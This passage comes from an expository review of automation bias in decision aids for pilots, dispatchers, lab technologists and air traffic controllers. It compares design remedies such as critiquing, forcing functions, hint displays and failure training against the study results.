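Layton and colleagues also suggested alerting the pilot when a route ran too close to a developing hazard, or preventing the computer from suggesting such a route. The limit is hard to set. With the invented forecast error used earlier (a standard deviation of 15 miles), a storm has about a 25% chance of reaching a route ten miles away and about a 2% chance of reaching one thirty miles away. A thirty-mile limit would probably have flagged the eastern route from Cheyenne. It might also have flagged the computer's route on the Portland flight, which passed fairly close to a storm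 but which Layton and colleagues considered reasonable. To separate the two, the alert would have to account for the unusual volatility of Texas summer storms. A designer who had thought of that could have built it into the route search instead.

The researchers recommended displays that show turbulence and precipitation together at each altitude, animate the weather over the whole flight, and make clear whether a map shows current or forecast weather. The last change might have helped pilot S6, who planned his first legs from the wrong map. None of these changes would show how far the forecast might be wrong, although the researchers also asked in general terms for displays that bring out what important data implies. A wide band around each storm would show the possible error.

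Finally, they proposed that dispatchers and crews check each other's routes. A second reviewer helps most when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 40% of flaws. If they miss them independently, 16% get past both. If the computer's suggestion sways both of them, so that the second person misses 80% of what the first missed, 32% get through. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals. An airline should therefore not count on the 16% figure.

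### Helping pilots before they have to decide

*Beyond Recommendations* describes a test of a different kind of aid. Thirty-two professional pilots flew a simulator with a tablet that listed nearby airports and the weather, runway and fuel for each. When something went wrong, the pilot had to choose where to land.

Eight pilots used each of four versions. One version only listed the facts. Another recommended up to three airports once the emergency began. A third recommended nothing but highlighted possible problems at each airport, even during normal flight, so that pilots could plan ahead. The fourth highlighted these problems in normal flight and recommended airports in an emergency.

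On the last of three flights, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But other aircraft bound for Hamburg would also be diverting to Hanover, and the aid had no data on traffic. Nothing on the tablet showed the problem, so pilots had to think of it themselves. Four other pilots had raised it without prompting while the researchers were designing the flight, so professional pilots could be expected to know about it.

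| Version of the aid | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Ruled out Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The pull of the recommendation, H₁ − H₀, was 6/8 − 1/8, or 62.5 percentage points (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.04). This is better evidence than the Cheyenne flight that a recommendation can draw pilots towards a plan with a hidden flaw, but it comes from a single flawed plan, which every pilot saw after two flights with sound recommendations.

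The evidence for the new design is weaker. Three of the eight pilots who had hints as well as recommendations chose Hanover, compared with six of the eight who had recommendations alone. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about three times in ten.

The pilots' reasoning also gives some support to the idea behind the hints. Of the eight pilots who had only recommendations, three set them aside and considered other airports first. Two of these three, but none of the other five, ruled out Hanover because of traffic. This fits the claim that people think beyond the software more easily when they don't start from its answer, though those three may instead have been more careful pilots to begin with.

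The highlights also misled some pilots. Berlin would have been a good choice, but its runway was slightly wet and the aid highlighted this in red. Pilots without the highlights dismissed the wet runway briefly or didn't mention it. Pilots who saw them found the colour hard to ignore, even when they judged the runway safe. "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good," one said. Even a highlight is advice, and its designer has to decide when it should appear without knowing the whole situation.

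Preparation probably helped little on this flight. Pilots had mostly prepared for an emergency that would require a quick landing, whereas the closure left them plenty of time and made it more important to land near Hamburg. Preparation was more useful when a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic. Pilots with both hints and recommendations chose an airport 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone, although the evidence for this difference is also modest (p = 0.073).

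The hints did not appear to slow pilots down when the advice was sound. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds faster than those with only the facts. All 32 pilots accepted the highlights in principle, but eleven rejected the idea of recommendations or found them unhelpful. However, the hints require attention during normal flight, and a pilot who is busy then may not prepare anything.

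### Having the person work first

In a critiquing design, the person plans first and the computer then comments on the plan. Guerlain, Smith and their colleagues tested this design with medical technologists who identify antibodies in patients' blood. Smith had also worked on the flight-planning experiments.

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared technologists who used a critiquing program with others who had no computer support. The critiquing group made significantly fewer misdiagnoses across four test cases (p < 0.000005), but the comparison shows only that critiquing is better than no help.

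In *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, Guerlain and colleagues report a pilot study in which 32 certified technologists used two versions of a program. One version completed parts of the analysis on request, while the other monitored technologists as they did the analysis themselves and criticised their work. Technologists made 29% more errors with the version that did part of the work for them. This is a relative increase, so 10 errors in every 100 analyses would become about 13.

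The order of work may explain the advantage. A technologist who already has an answer can compare it with the computer's objection, and a disagreement is a reason to recheck both. The design is also safer when a case falls outside the program's competence. Suppose technologists working alone get 20% of cases wrong and the program catches 90% of those errors, leaving errors in 2% of cases. If the program can't assess a case and makes no comment, the error rate returns to 20%, the same as without the program. A program that proposes answers could push the rate above 20%.

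This holds only if people work as carefully as they would alone. They might treat a lack of objections from the program as approval, as readers of breast X-rays may have done when the software marked nothing. A mistaken objection could also lead someone to abandon a correct answer.

In flight planning, a critiquing program would need better knowledge than the program that proposed the routes. Pilot S6 sketched the eastern route from Cheyenne himself. If Layton and colleagues' program had checked his plan against its default limits, it would have found no rain or turbulence forecast along it and given no warning. Critiquing guards against errors that the person makes and the computer can recognise, but the program did not model the danger on this route. Critiquing also leaves the person to do all the planning, which can be a disadvantage when there are many possible plans, as some of the sketching-only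 pilots found.

### Forcing people to think before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions, such as the questions Ghosh and colleagues asked about AI-written plans, began in fields like medicine and aviation. Examples there include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a requirement that doctors consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) analysed the answers of 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a substitute with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so it suggested replacing a different one.

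Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. These three forcing functions produced similar results, so the researchers combined the data from them. When the AI was wrong, participants in these three groups chose the ingredient it suggested removing in 48% of their answers, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion at once.

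Buçinca and colleagues report how often people chose the right ingredient across all meals (A) and on the meals where the AI was wrong (W). The AI was right on the other three-quarters, so the share of correct answers on those was

(A − 0.25 × W) / 0.75.

The last row of the table uses this formula.

| Share who chose the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
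| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing functions made people much better at handling wrong suggestions, though people using them still did far worse than people with no AI. When the AI was right, forcing functions seem to have lowered performance by about 5 points. The total barely changed because the large gain applied to only a quarter of the meals and was mostly offset by this smaller loss on the rest.

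Let q again be the share of suggestions that are wrong. On these figures, a forcing function increases the number of correct answers only if

19 × q > 5 × (1 − q),

which means that q must exceed about 21%. With an aid that is wrong 5% of the time, people would get about 4 more answers wrong in every 100. The loss of 5 points is imprecise and could really be zero, which would remove the problem. An airline might also accept several slightly inefficient routes in exchange for avoiding one dangerous one. Either way, a step that slows down every decision is hardest to justify when the aid is usually right.

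The error in this experiment was also fairly visible. The missing ingredient was on the plate, and about half of the people without AI identified it. Asking people to decide first helps them check the computer only if their own answers have a reasonable chance of being right, so it will catch few errors that most people would miss unaided.

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing functions mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, but their results for overreliance support this only weakly. The share who followed a wrong suggestion fell from 77% to 57% among people who enjoy such thinking and from 50% to 37% among the others. Only the first drop was statistically significant, though the two were fairly similar in size. Both groups also became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, rising from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. With or without a forcing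 function, the people who enjoy effortful thinking were more likely to follow the AI's errors, while the others made more mistakes of their own.

Participants found the forcing functions more complex to use than an immediate suggestion. When the AI was wrong, people tended to perform best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so users' preferences were again a poor guide for designers.

Forcing functions do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who get less enjoyment from effortful thinking. The result may differ because more thought might not lead people to a sure answer about the risk of violence, as it can when they look for the rice on a plate. The particular steps the researchers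 used might also explain the difference.

### Showing what the advice depends on

A designer can make the evidence against a bad plan easier to find instead of asking people to think harder. *Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC* summarises a 2017 experiment by Borst and colleagues on advice for keeping aircraft apart. The advice depended on data that can be wrong, such as the position reports that aircraft broadcast. Controllers had a radar screen and a diagram of the solutions open to an aircraft, and Borst and colleagues added explicit links between the two displays. The links significantly improved people's ability to detect and diagnose faults when traffic was complex.

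Such links presumably help because they let the user trace advice back to the data behind it. A route planner could similarly link each leg to the nearest storm and show how far off recent forecasts for that storm had been. On the Cheyenne flight, this would have displayed the program's hidden assumption. But it would have helped only with that assumption, and only if the designers had recognised it as important.

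*AI Watchdog* also describes research in which a data analysis program split its work into subgoals and assumptions that users could edit, which helped them check and steer the results. Such a list can include only the assumptions that the software represents. The aid that recommended Hanover did not represent traffic, so it could not have listed "traffic will be normal" as something to check.

A simpler approach is to display the computer's confidence. *Beyond Recommendations* cites several studies in which this helped people decide when to rely on advice. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, however, a message that gave the AI's confidence when it was uncertain made no significant difference. Confidence figures also fail when they misstate the computer's reliability. A flight planner that treats the forecast as certain would show full confidence that the eastern route was clear.

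There is less evidence that general explanations of how an aid works help people reject poor plans. Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022), in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, asked 247 people online to check plans for delivery trucks. Four simulated aids proposed plans that achieved between 40% and 100% of the best possible result, and the researchers made the flawed plans look plausible. Participants read a text description of the method, a flowchart, worked tables or no explanation at all. They rated the text easiest to understand and the flowchart hardest. Frame and colleagues did not report the more important result, whether any of the formats helped people correct more errors.

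Participants trusted the worst aid less than the perfect one, but still produced worse plans with every flawed aid than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues suggest that people stayed anchored to the proposed plan even when they doubted it. They may be right, but some difference would appear without anchoring, because anyone who received a perfect plan could get a perfect score by leaving it alone. The aid's accuracy also explained less than 4% of the variation in people's results on the first two maps, and 1% or less on the last two. If people had mostly accepted the proposals, accuracy would have explained nearly all the variation. A group that planned without an aid would have shown how much harm the flawed proposals did.

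### Training people with an aid that fails

Operators can also learn from watching an aid fail before they use it for real work. In 2008, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, using the life-support simulation that Manzey and colleagues later used to study wrong diagnoses. They analysed results from 23 engineering students, all of whom they had warned that the aid could fail and told to check the system. For about half of the students, the aid also failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults during training. The experimenter gave each student feedback on the faults they had caught, so that they would notice these failures.

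In the test that followed, the aid again missed a fault. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% did not notice it in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well, with 22% and 18% failing to notice in time. The warning alone had done little, and the first group apparently learned from the first missed fault what the second had learned in training.

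At the end of the test, the aid raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. Seventy-four percent of the students followed the diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Training with missed alarms had made students look at the system more often when the aid gave no alarm, but it had not made them check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly.

Bahner and colleagues found the reverse pattern in an earlier experiment from the same laboratory. Students who met false diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more carefully, but did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm. In both experiments, the students seem to have learned which part of the aid could fail and focused on that part. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it leaves them exposed to kinds of failure they have not seen.

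This limits what operators can learn from an aid's visible failures. In the later experiment by Manzey and colleagues, an early wrong diagnosis helped protect students against a second one, but both failures were of the same kind, and the same check would expose either. A dispatcher who has seen an aid route a flight through a storm may learn to look for storms on the route. This would not help with a route that avoids every forecast storm, or with an airport that is about to fill up. The programmers became more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly, so there is little reason to expect a greater benefit here.

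Nobody in these experiments trained people on obvious errors and then tested them on subtle errors of the same kind. An airline could test this by showing one group of dispatchers plainly bad routes and another group routes with hidden flaws, then explaining each flaw. Both groups would then judge new routes with hidden flaws, mixed with enough sound routes to show whether the training had only made them suspicious of every route.

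The training creates extra work when the aid is right. Students who had experienced missed alarms asked for about a third more information per minute while the system was running normally (19.1 requests compared with 14.4). In a control room, that would leave operators less time for other work. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The experiments that exposed trainees to failures suggest that the right training can reduce it substantially, which is compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate.

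### When people reject sound advice

All of these designs try to make people more critical, but people can already be too critical. In the experiment with meals, the AI alone would have identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, while people who had its help did so 56% or 57% of the time. They followed too many of its errors, but they also failed to choose the right ingredient on roughly three in ten of the meals where the AI was right.

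Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, gave 16 professional air traffic controllers advice on how to keep aircraft apart. Controllers accepted advice more often, and responded to it faster, when it matched their own way of solving the problem. But some controllers rejected their own earlier solutions when the researchers presented them as advice from the computer.

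*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015), a follow-up with 14 controllers, examined three possible reasons. Controllers might not solve the same problem the same way every time, they might be biased against advice because of its source, or the display might affect how they judge it.

The first reason is that controllers are inconsistent, which doesn't require any distrust of computers. For example, a controller who chooses the same solution 80% of the time, and accepts only advice that matches their preference at that moment, would reject their own earlier solution 20% of the time. A researcher would have to measure this inconsistency first and count only rejections above that level as evidence of bias.

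Designers might conclude that an aid should learn each user's habits and give advice that matches them. *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016) describes another experiment, in which nine trainee controllers also accepted matching advice more often. The difference was about as large as in earlier studies but not statistically significant, as one might expect with so few people.

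Personalised advice could lead people to reject fewer sound plans, but it does not protect them against poor ones. A dispatcher who tends to send flights through gaps between storms would receive suggestions to do the same. The dispatcher would find them convincing, and there would be no disagreement that might prompt a second look.

### Which step each design protects

A planner can go wrong when searching for options, comparing them, allowing for uncertainty, or making the final check. The table matches each design to the step it mainly protects. Most of the tests involved diagnoses or simple choices instead of plans, so their results may not apply to route planning.

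| Design | Step it protects | Evidence on poor advice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan from each solution class | Search | Untested proposal from 1994 | People may fixate on the set offered |
| Alert near a developing hazard | Attention to uncertainty | Untested proposal from 1994 | False alarms on reasonable routes |
| Second reviewer | Final check | Untested proposal from 1994; automation bias also affects teams | Another person's time |
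| Hints before the emergency, then recommendations | Search and comparison | 3 of 8 pilots chose the poor airport, compared with 6 of 8 with recommendations alone; could be chance | No delay found; badly chosen highlights can mislead |
| Critiquing | Search and final check | Fewer errors than with no support; 29% more errors when the program did part of the work | The person does the whole task |
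| Forcing functions | Comparison | Following wrong suggestions fell from 64% to 48%; no benefit in psychiatric risk judgements | About 5 points fewer correct answers when the AI was right; more complex to use |
| Links between advice and its data | Attention to uncertainty | Better fault detection in complex traffic | Designers must know which data matters |
| Training with failures of the aid | Final check | Following a wrong diagnosis fell from 20% to under 5% after an earlier one; no effect after missed alarms | More checking when the aid is right |
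| Advice matched to the user's habits | None | Untested; it makes people accept advice more often | May hide errors that the user would also make |
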